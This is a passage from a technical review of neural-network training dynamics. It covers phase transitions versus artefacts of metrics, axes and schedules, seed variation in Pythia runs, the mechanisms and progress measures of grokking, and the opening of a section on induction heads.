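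Once the loss plateaus at its best possible value, no further learning can lower it on that data, but a plateau above that value may be either temporary or permanent. When Parley trained three-layer models on the mixed sentences, none reached the final level, even after about 10 million steps and with several training settings. He conjectures that the task needs at least four layers. The loss curves are equally consistent with three layers being enough and the last plateau being very long.

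## When a sudden change is a phase transition

Machine-learning researchers often call a sudden change in a model a phase transition. The term comes from physics, where it has a stricter meaning and a large body of theory behind it. A steep curve isn't enough to show that this theory applies, and a curve can be steep even when nothing inside the network changed suddenly.

### The strict meaning

In physics, a phase transition needs an order parameter, a control parameter and a limit. The order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes the two phases, and the control parameter is whatever the experimenter varies. For an iron magnet, the order parameter is the magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms line up, and the control parameter is the temperature. Above about 770 °C the magnetisation is zero.

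In any finite piece of iron, the measurable quantities change smoothly with temperature, though the change may happen over too narrow a range to distinguish from a jump. A true discontinuity appears only in the limit as the number of atoms goes to infinity. Either the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils, or its slope does, as in iron.

Zhao carries this definition over to neural networks. The curve for each finite model is smooth, but as the models grow, the curves approach one with a sharp change at some critical value λ_c. A simple example is

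A_s(λ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(λ − λ_c)))

where A is the ability, λ the control parameter and s the size of the system. The ability rises from 10% to 90% over a width of 4.39/s, which is 0.44 when s is 10 and 0.0044 when s is 1,000. In the limit it is a step. So the way to test for a strict transition is to measure the width at several sizes and see whether it shrinks towards zero. One steep curve from one model can't show this.

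Whether a sudden change counts as a phase transition can also depend on the time axis. In the two-weight model of a plateau, whose output is the product ab, the output takes about 2.2 units of time to climb from 10% to 90% of its target, however small the starting weights are. Smaller weights only delay the climb, so in ordinary time it never becomes a jump. But if we divide time by the time the model needs to get halfway to the target, the climb takes 0.48 units when the product starts at 0.0001 and 0.095 when it starts at 10⁻²⁰, so the curve approaches a step as the starting weights shrink. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who calls the drop in loss a phase transition should state the limit and the time axis.

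Some solvable models do come with a stated limit. Zhao describes one in which a simplified attention layer learns to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. The input dimension, prompt length and number of distinct training tasks go to infinity in fixed proportions, while the number of training prompts grows as the square of the dimension. The model memorises the training tasks when there are few relative to the dimension, and learns to solve new ones when there are many. Singular learning theory has its own strict definition of a phase transition, for Bayesian learners.

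### When the loose meaning is enough

Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal representations, and they explicitly say it need not be discontinuous. This broad definition is enough for many claims. A researcher can show that a circuit formed between two checkpoints just by examining both. In their survey, Barez and colleagues also argue that tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one if a little more training can add a capability. That argument requires only that the change is fast compared with the interval between tests.

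The strict meaning matters when someone predicts that finer measurements would show no intermediate stages, or that the change will be sharper in larger models. It also matters when someone applies results from physics, such as the growing fluctuations that often precede a critical point, because these results depend on the limit and may not hold in a system without one.

### Thresholded metrics

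In 2022, researchers led by Jason Wei reported that language models acquire some abilities abruptly as they get larger. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Their central claim was that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities look emergent, while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable improvement (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

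Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model with per-token accuracy p gets a fraction p¹⁰ of the answers right. For the losses below, suppose also that the model gives each correct token probability p.

| Per-token accuracy | Per-token loss (nats) | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
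| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.47 nats and raises the exact-match rate by 11 percentage points, while going from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the loss by less than half as much but raises the exact-match rate by 80 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match rate might look for a mechanism that formed late, even though most of the improvement in the loss came early.

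The size of the jump depends on the assumption that token errors are independent. If each answer is instead either entirely right or entirely wrong, a per-token accuracy of 0.8 gives an exact-match rate of 0.8, and the jump mostly disappears. It therefore helps to check how errors are distributed before attributing a jump to the metric.

Exact-match scoring can satisfy the formal definition of a phase transition, which is a discontinuity in a stated limit. As the answer length n grows, the score pⁿ goes to 0 for every per-token accuracy p below 1 and stays at 1 when p is exactly 1. The discontinuity at p = 1 comes entirely from the scoring rule.

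Schaeffer and colleagues also blamed small test sets. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten, so its early progress usually doesn't show up in the score.

Zhao identifies mixing easy and hard questions as another cause. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of both. As models grow, accuracy on the easy half falls from 60% to 40% while accuracy on the hard half rises from 0% to 20%, so the overall score stays at 30%. Once the easy half stops getting worse, the overall score starts to rise, although accuracy on the hard half is only rising as it did before.

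### Jumps that survive a better metric

The choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests intermediate checkpoints on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Besides accuracy, it uses two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three measures start to improve only when the pretraining loss falls below a certain value. The paper defines an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have.

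This makes the aggregate loss the control parameter. The threshold comes from testing the ability directly, so this is a more modest use of the loss than inferring mechanisms from the curve's shape. The change is a phase transition only in the loose sense, because no limit is involved.

A continuous metric can also make a gradual change look sudden. If the loss on an answer falls steadily by 2 nats at a time, the probability of that answer might go from 0.001 to 0.007, 0.055 and then 0.40. On a linear axis, the probability looks nearly flat and then jumps.

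The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where it finds that jumps persist, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. It also objects to the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as emergent. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, which is the total rise of 85 points divided by a typical step of 10. That falls below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump. Even so, about 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with the strongest breakthroughs stayed emergent in Schaeffer and colleagues' own analysis, according to Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. (BIG-Bench is a large collection of tests for language models, and this is a different Zhao.)

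The best evidence that a sudden change isn't just an effect of the metric comes from per-token losses, which have no threshold. Some tokens' losses fall suddenly at the same point in runs with different seeds. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, in generated text, several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. This makes a scoring artefact unlikely, but it doesn't show that the cause lies inside the network, because a change in how the network is trained could affect all the measures at once.

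### Schedules, axes and missing checkpoints

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. When engineers cut it abruptly during training, the loss usually drops abruptly too, though the network may have learned nothing new at that moment. If we picture the loss landscape as a narrow valley, the loss drops because smaller steps no longer carry the weights up the steep sides.

Most runs also start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. If it climbs linearly, the sum of the learning rates so far grows as the square of the step number, so it quadruples between steps 256 and 512. A process that advances steadily with this sum will seem to accelerate when plotted against steps. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate at which representations of linguistic information change in Pythia models roughly follows the learning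 rate. This rate of change peaks near step 2,000, when the warm-up ends, and then declines.

A logarithmic time axis can create a plateau. Suppose a skill improves as 1 − e^(−t/1000), where t is the training step. On a linear axis, it improves fastest at the start. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, the length of a Pythia run, the curve looks flat for the first two of its five decades, climbs from 10% at step 105 to 90% at step 2,303, and then levels off. This S-shape makes the skill appear to have a delayed onset, although it improves from the first step.

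Smoothing usually blurs real jumps, but it can also add false ones. If a plotted loss is the average of the last 100 steps, one bad batch with a loss 5 nats above normal raises the curve by 0.05 nats. The curve stays up for 100 steps and then drops by the same amount when the bad batch leaves the window, even though nothing unusual happened in training at that step.

Any change looks instantaneous if it falls between two checkpoints. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at step 1,000 and every thousandth step after that. A change that took 400 steps could appear in these data as a single jump.

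### Fifty runs of Pythia

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell whether a jump is typical. Van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 more Pythia models, which gave them ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs of each size differed in their starting weights and in how the data was divided into batches.

The timing was mostly consistent. Benchmark accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 at every model size, and linguistic information in the representations levelled off around step 10,000. The models agreed much less about individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. The researchers suspect that the early peak arose because all the models gave the same wrong default answers.

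They also divided each run into phases by fitting a statistical model with five hidden states to summaries of the weights, such as their overall size and spread. Nearly all runs passed through the states in order, and in the 160-million-parameter models the first transition came at step 2,000 for every seed. However, such a statistical model will tend to divide even a smooth run into five phases. Agreement between seeds can show that a transition is reproducible, but it doesn't rule out an external cause, because all the runs had the same learning-rate schedule. Testing whether the transition depends on the schedule would require runs with a different one.

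Two of the ten largest models were exceptions. Their losses spiked, their accuracy suddenly fell, and they finished well below the others. Both had left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped, which might serve as an early warning. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final accuracy reliably. The near-perfect fit on complete runs (R² = 0.99) is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it uses counts of five states to explain ten results, two of which are extreme.

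### When luck decides which side of the jump a model lands on

Zhao and colleagues studied abilities that are more sensitive to the seed. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly couldn't. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful cluster.

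Chance differences between training runs can produce a sudden jump in a scaling curve even when the average score rises steadily. Suppose successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average score rises from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, while the most common score is 5% at the two smaller sizes and 90% at the two larger ones. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing the score jump once from 5% to 90% and stay there, and the size at which it jumps depends on luck.

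In the real experiment, the most common accuracy also jumped while the average rose more smoothly. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly changed gradually too. However, successful models appeared abruptly as depth increased, with none at two layers and a cluster at three. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum capacity for the task. As it stands, this change can't be a strict phase transition in depth, because the number of layers is always a whole number and can't vary continuously.

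The researchers also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure. Two clusters remained, so they were not a product of exact-match scoring.

For a test closer to a real language model, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When 10% of the data was MMLU, one group of models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. The other group scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With 5% MMLU data almost all the models failed, and with more than 20% none did. When they used a model three times as large, no copy failed at 10%.

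The losses on MMLU answers also fell into separate clusters, but the models' training losses had a smooth distribution with a single peak. The aggregate loss therefore did not visibly show which models had learned to answer the questions. The experiment only approximates pretraining from scratch, since every copy inherited most of its weights from the same model, and the successful copies had mainly relearned a format.

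Averaging over runs can also hide sudden drops in loss that happen at different times, just as a group's average learning curve can hide sudden progress by its members. Researchers can recover the drops by lining up the runs at their own drops before averaging, but this can also create a drop that wasn't there. Even curves of pure noise, if lined up at their steepest drops, will have an average with a steep drop in the middle.

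### A change of sign in benchmark scores

Two papers from 2026 borrow more from physics. In the first, *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin fits one power law to the losses of eight Pythia models and reports a transition in the relationship between two benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short description, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. For each pair of neighbouring model sizes, Amin divides the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score and calls the result the coupling. A negative coupling means truthfulness gets worse as reasoning gets better.

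He reports that the coupling is negative in small models and positive in large ones, with the sign changing at about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 13.4 billion). The interval extends past the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, so the data are compatible with no sign change in the family. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two benchmarks across all eight models. If that is right, the two models above 3.5 billion lie close to the same falling line as the rest, which makes a reversal unlikely.

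The coupling could serve as an order parameter and model size as a control parameter, but Amin doesn't take a limit in which the change becomes discontinuous. His formula for the coupling is γ₀ log₁₀(N/N_c), where N is the number of parameters and N_c the critical size. This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, crossing zero at N_c. The slope of a smooth U-shaped curve changes sign at the bottom, and earlier researchers had already described the truthfulness scores as U-shaped. Amin describes the comparison with superconductors as a formal parallel, and the measurements don't depend on it.

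Amin also finds that the negative correlation becomes positive, at +0.963, when he divides every score by the width of the model. He takes this as evidence of a bottleneck at the output layer, but warns that dividing both scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation. Suppose one score rises from 30 to 60 while the other falls from 25 to 20, and the width grows from 1 to 10 units. After the division, both scores fall, the first from 30 to 6 and the second from 25 to 2.

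The most important claim for loss curves is that the relationship between two abilities can change while the loss follows one power law. This claim can be true without a phase transition. Amin reports that the relationship changes sign in several model families, but he fits the power law only to Pythia, where the confidence interval leaves the sign change in doubt.

### A jump between two checkpoints

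The second paper comes closer to the strict definition. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe how a network represents a document at each layer with two numbers:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here δ is the gap between the document's average representation and that of 95 other documents, and C is the covariance of the representations within the document. A high u means the document is easy to tell apart from the others. The second number, d_C, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the document's tokens vary.

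Plotting these two numbers layer by layer as a document passes through a model gives a path. In eight trained models from five families, the paths entered the same small region and stayed there, while in 156 networks with random weights, most drifted away from it. Song and colleagues call these the working phase and the drifting phase. They place the border between the phases where trained models account for half of the nearby measurements, after weighting the two groups equally.

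They then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Their order parameter is the share of deep-layer measurements that fall in the working region, and their control parameter is the training step. Between steps 256 and 512, the share rose from almost zero to a large majority. Over the same interval, a measure of how much each layer's movement across the map continues the previous layer's fell from about 0.5 to about 0. A third quantity, the rate at which neighbouring paths converge, became positive without a jump.

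Several of the external causes could explain this change. No checkpoint exists between steps 256 and 512, so the change might have taken anywhere from one step to 250. The interval falls within the warm-up, and the paper plots it on a logarithmic axis. The order parameter is also a thresholded metric. It counts points on one side of a border, so it will jump when a tight cluster of points drifts steadily across. The second quantity has no threshold, so its fall is better evidence that something changed quickly.

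The order parameter alone doesn't separate the phases, either. At step 0, before any training, 89% of the measurements already fall in the working region, but Song and colleagues assign this checkpoint to the drifting phase because its paths are still moving steadily and only happen to be passing through that region.

The training result does not involve a limit. The researchers expect the border between the map's regions to narrow in deeper networks, but that expectation is not about training, which they studied in only one run of one model. The change is therefore a phase transition in the loose sense, but whether it is one in the strict sense remains untested. Testing this would be fairly easy, since the first 512 steps are less than 0.4% of Pythia's training. Saving a checkpoint at every step would show how long the change takes, and repeating this at several model sizes would show whether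 it gets narrower as the models grow.

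## Grokking: late drops in test loss

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on test data for a long time before improving, sometimes to perfect accuracy. Researchers have worked out exactly what some grokking networks compute, so grokking is a good test of whether a sudden drop in loss shows when a mechanism forms.

### The original finding

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. They presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no information about which numbers were close together. In the best-known run, they trained the network on half the table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. Validation loss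 rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then fell.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a task about combining permutations, when 25% to 30% of the table was available for training, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, the training and validation curves stayed close together.

A late drop in test loss does not by itself show that the network memorised its examples, made no further progress for a long time, and then suddenly learned the rule. Beren Millidge made an early proposal close to this account, suggesting that training wanders at random among weights that fit the training data until it happens to reach some that generalise.

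The usual graph of grokking makes the drop in test loss look more sudden than it is because the time axis is logarithmic. If the drop begins at step 100,000 of a million-step run, the steps before it fill only the first tenth of a linear axis, and the improvement could fill much of the rest. Neither axis can show whether anything useful was forming inside the network before the drop.

### Inside a network that groks

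In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set) with weight decay. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

The researchers then worked out the algorithm from the finished network's weights and activations. It was the one that Zhong and colleagues later called Clock, which adds numbers as angles on a circle:

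1. The embedding turns each number a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) for a few frequencies w_k = 2πk/113. This network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Following standard trigonometric identities, attention and the MLP multiply these values together and add or subtract the products. This gives the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b).
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score that is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies.

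One frequency would not be enough, because each wave also nearly peaks at some wrong answers. An answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998 at k = 14, where the correct answer gets 1, but it gets −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the waves separates it from the correct answer.

The five waves account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of their frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Four networks trained with other random seeds used the same algorithm with different frequencies.

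Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to define two progress measures, continuous quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. To compute the restricted loss, they keep only a constant and the parts of the output at the key frequencies. This loss is low when the Fourier circuit can solve the task by itself. To compute the excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and evaluate the network on the training data. This loss is low when the network has memorised the training examples and so can fit them without the circuit.

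Calculating both at earlier points in the run revealed three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the second phase, the network gradually shifted from memorising answers to calculating them. The training loss hardly changed, because both methods give the right answers on training pairs. On test pairs, the memorising components interfered with the circuit that calculated the answers.

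As a simplified example of this interference, suppose that for some test pair the circuit gives the correct answer a score of 8, the memorising components give a wrong answer a score of 12, and the other answers can be ignored. Softmax then gives the correct answer a probability of 1.8%. If the score from the memorising components falls to 4, that probability rises to 98.2%, although the circuit hasn't changed.

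Weight decay drives the cleanup, because the Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly while the circuit forms and sharply during cleanup. So the drop in test loss coincided with a fairly rapid internal change, which was mostly the removal of memorising components. Dating the circuit's formation from the test loss would have missed 8,000 epochs of growth.

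The same circuit can also form without grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60% or more of the pairs, the networks learned the same algorithm but generalised immediately.

### Why the delay?

In most explanations, the network finds a poor solution quickly and a better one slowly, but the explanations differ on why the better one takes longer.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) define a circuit's efficiency as how large a score it can produce for a given size of weights. Once every training answer is correct, larger scores still lower the cross-entropy loss, while weight decay penalises large weights. A network can therefore improve by moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one. In their account, grokking happens if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but is learned more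 slowly.

They first checked this in a simulation where the network learned the strengths of two fixed lookup tables. When the generalising table was less efficient, the test loss stayed high. When the network learned both strengths equally quickly, the training and test losses fell together.

The theory also makes predictions about real networks. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, but a general rule covers new examples without any increase. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a dataset smaller than this, it should go back to memorising.

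Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking, and they observed it in their experiments. Test accuracy fell from very high to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, as they had also predicted. Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because nobody had reported it before and the predictions were quite specific.

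They also looked for semi-grokking, a late rise to moderate accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it, and one example reached 83% accuracy. This is weaker support, since the theory allowed semi-grokking but didn't require it.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, offer a simpler explanation based on the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. If the weights start out too large, the network quickly finds a solution that fits the training data but generalises badly. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm from its starting value w₀ to a value w_c at which the network generalises. If nothing else affects the norm, this takes

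t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

where γ is the strength of weight decay. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. In a small artificial task, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was indeed inversely proportional to γ, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on it.

Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by enlarging the starting weights and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. They nearly eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task by holding the weight norm at a small value. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation unclear.

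A third explanation comes from Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In lazy training, a network keeps roughly the features it started with and learns how to combine them, much like a linear model. In rich training, the features themselves change. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when three conditions hold:

- The starting features don't suit the task.
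- The network starts in the lazy regime.
- There is enough data to generalise eventually, but not enough to keep the training and test losses together.

This explanation has the advantage of not requiring weight decay, which Power and colleagues didn't use in their best-known run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may also favor efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

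The explanations can overlap. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes fast convergence to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards one with a smaller norm. Varma and colleagues regard large starting weights as one possible reason why a generalising circuit takes longer to learn. But the theories differ about the plateau. If circuits are competing, the generalising one should be growing during the plateau, while on a strict lazy-to-rich account the features should barely change.

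### The same curve without a circuit

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows grokking in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Its task was to match the outputs of another linear model, so there was no circuit to form.

Let λ be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. When λ is below 1, late in training,

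L_test ≈ L_train / (1 − √λ)²

If λ, the ratio of inputs to training examples, is 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss. Both fall at the same exponential rate, so the test loss reaches any given level later. Levi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a small threshold, so accuracy jumped when the loss became low enough, without any special change inside the model. For a model with 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, their formula gives a delay of about 56,000 steps with 1,111 training examples, but only about 40 steps with 10,000.

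Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the loss itself can show grokking in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, so an accuracy threshold isn't necessary either. Their model has more weights than training examples, so the data leaves some directions in weight space undetermined. Along those directions, only weight decay acts on the random starting weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηγ at each step, where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay coefficient.

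In the simplest case, the correct output is always zero. The training loss falls quickly, but the part of the test loss that comes from the undetermined directions falls only as e^(−2ηγt). If ηγ is 0.00001, this part has fallen by 10% at about step 5,300 and by 90% at about step 115,000. The long plateau before the drop appears only on a logarithmic time axis, which Xu and colleagues note is common in graphs of grokking. They proved that reducing the weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long.

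In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from the similarities between examples. They induced grokking on arithmetic datasets by adding irrelevant inputs.

Models other than neural networks can also form structured computation when they grok. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Mallinar and others on a kernel method that learns its features without gradient descent. The method groks modular arithmetic, and its features implement the same Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in transformers. The shape of the loss curve can't distinguish this case from the linear models.

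### Loss spikes and the slingshot effect

In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described the slingshot mechanism, which is visible in the training curves, and suggested that it could explain grokking, especially without weight decay. Adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, sometimes go through repeated bursts of instability. The training loss spikes, the weight norm grows rapidly, and test performance may improve around the same time.

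Later experiments showed that grokking doesn't require slingshots. Nanda and colleagues saw slingshots in two-layer transformers, but many of their one-layer transformers grokked without any. They could also create slingshots in a one-layer model by calculating the loss with less numerical precision. Most of Varma and colleagues' networks also grokked without slingshots, and *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) presents a model that groks without slingshots, regularisation or precision effects.

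Slingshots may still contribute to grokking in some runs. Nanda and colleagues speculate that, without weight decay, slingshots favour simpler solutions much as weight decay does. However, Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Prieto and others that floating-point errors in the softmax can prevent grokking when there is no regularisation. A network may therefore fail to grok because of rounding errors rather than a lack of slingshots.

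### Do newer measures predict grokking?

Researchers need to know the finished network's key frequencies to calculate restricted and excluded loss. Nanda and colleagues also tried calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest, which gave similar results. Researchers could do this during training, but only if they already expected a Fourier algorithm. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the test loss would drop.

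Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that existing measures describe properties of networks with small weights without proving that those properties are necessary. They argue that weight decay makes the embeddings more uniform, and that the distribution of the training data limits how accurate the network can then become. For addition modulo p, they propose the measure

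MED = (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖

where φ(i) is the embedding of the number i. It is the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers.

Gu and colleagues report that this measure and the test loss change almost identically. The measure is therefore convenient when no test data is available, but it can't be used to predict when the test loss will drop. It also isn't adjusted for the size of the embeddings, so it can fall simply because weight decay shrinks them.

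Nanda and colleagues' main network uses five frequencies. If all five had equal strength, neighbouring numbers would be about 1.67 embedding lengths apart, compared with about 1.41 for random embeddings of the same length. The measure could therefore fall in such a network only if the embeddings shrank. Gu and colleagues' claim about training data is a better candidate for a real prediction, since it implies that researchers can limit the final test accuracy by choosing which examples to train on.

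Truong and colleagues use spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a network's activations just before the output layer vary across independent directions:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d

Here d is the number of directions and p_k is the share of the variation along direction k. H is 1 if all the shares are equal and 0 if the activations vary along only one direction.

In ten runs, H fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. Accuracy may already have been rising by then, so the drop in H doesn't necessarily come before the improvement starts. The threshold also depends on the task, and was 0.655 for combining permutations. Researchers have to find it from runs that have already grokked.

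Truong and colleagues tried to forecast the time remaining until grokking. Their formula gave an average warning of 12,370 steps, but its 95% prediction interval was plus or minus 6,000 steps, and it explained only 54% of the variation. They also mixed representations to keep the entropy high, which delayed grokking by 8,304 steps on average, even when they matched the weight norm to normal runs.

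The intervention is evidence against an explanation based on weight norm alone. It doesn't isolate entropy as the cause, because mixing representations could also disrupt other computations. In MLPs, entropy fell but grokking didn't follow, so a monitor based on entropy could give false alarms.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separate a network's final layer, the readout, from everything before it. They measure the quality of the internal representations by projecting them onto random directions and counting how many directions a linear classifier needs to separate the classes at least half the time, with fewer directions meaning better representations. Unlike restricted loss, this measure doesn't require knowing the algorithm the network has learned.

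In three kinds of task, the representations improved gradually before test accuracy began to rise. Roughly 20% to 80% of their total improvement on training data came before that point, as did 5% to 50% of their total improvement on test data. This contradicts a strict lazy-to-rich account, although the cases near 5% come fairly close to it. Before grokking, updates to the readout also favoured the training examples over the test examples.

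In the MNIST version of grokking, the network's representations became worse during the delay before test loss fell, and a linear classifier trained on them became less accurate. With normal starting weights and the full dataset, both this decline and the grokking disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that the delay was an artefact of unusual training settings. The experiment by Liu and colleagues still shows that large starting weights can produce a grokking curve, but the curve did not reflect hidden progress.

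Chou and colleagues call their quantities diagnostic measures, not progress measures, and use them to compare explanations of completed runs. Barez and colleagues write that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective. For a prospective test, researchers would have to fix the measure, threshold and forecasting formula, then predict when new runs will grok before seeing their test results.

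### What carries over to language models

Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that the quantitative results transfer to language-model pretraining. Grokking experiments usually repeat a small dataset thousands of times, while most pretraining batches contain new text.

Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of new data by training a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, generating new sums at every step. The training and test losses coincided, so there was no grokking, but the loss still dropped suddenly several times as the model learned different digits. One of these drops was visible in the loss for a single digit but not in the average, because it overlapped with another. When they restricted training to 700 examples, grokking occurred.

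Sudden learning and a delay before test performance catches up with training performance are separate effects, and only sudden learning seems likely to be common in pretraining. The delay is more plausible when developers fine-tune a model many times on the same small dataset.

Varma and colleagues give another reason to expect smoother curves in language models. Their explanation of the sharp transition assumes one group of memorising circuits and one group of generalising circuits, with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and learning speed. Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 report of grokking-like changes that happen at different times during language-model pretraining. Changes spread out in this way could leave the average test loss smooth.

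## The bump in the loss and the formation of induction heads

Researchers first linked the early bump in language models' loss curves to induction heads because both appeared at about the same time. They have since tested the connection by changing the architecture, the training data and the loss.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a passage contains the tokens A B C, and later A B again. A model with an induction circuit will predict that C comes next, using two attention heads in different layers:

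1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the position after it. The position that holds C now also contains the information that B came before it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head, working at the second B, searches for positions where B came before. It finds C.
3. The induction head copies C to the output, which raises C's probability.

An attention head determines where to attend by comparing the contents of positions. C's position contains no information about B until the previous-token head copies it there, so a one-layer model of ordinary width can't carry out the search.

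The rule works for any tokens, including combinations the model has never seen. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by showing the model a random sequence of n tokens twice. For each head they calculate

PS = (1/n) Σ (attention from token i of the second copy to token i + 1 of the first copy)

This is the prefix-matching score. It measures only where the head attends, so a head can have a high score without helping the model copy anything.

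*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also reports evidence of a variant of the circuit in GPT-2. In this variant, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, so that the later head can attend to the position after it. Both versions copy the same token, so they could have the same effect on the loss.

### The evidence from 2022

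Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at saved points in training. The smallest had one layer and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, a quantity that later researchers named the token-loss difference:

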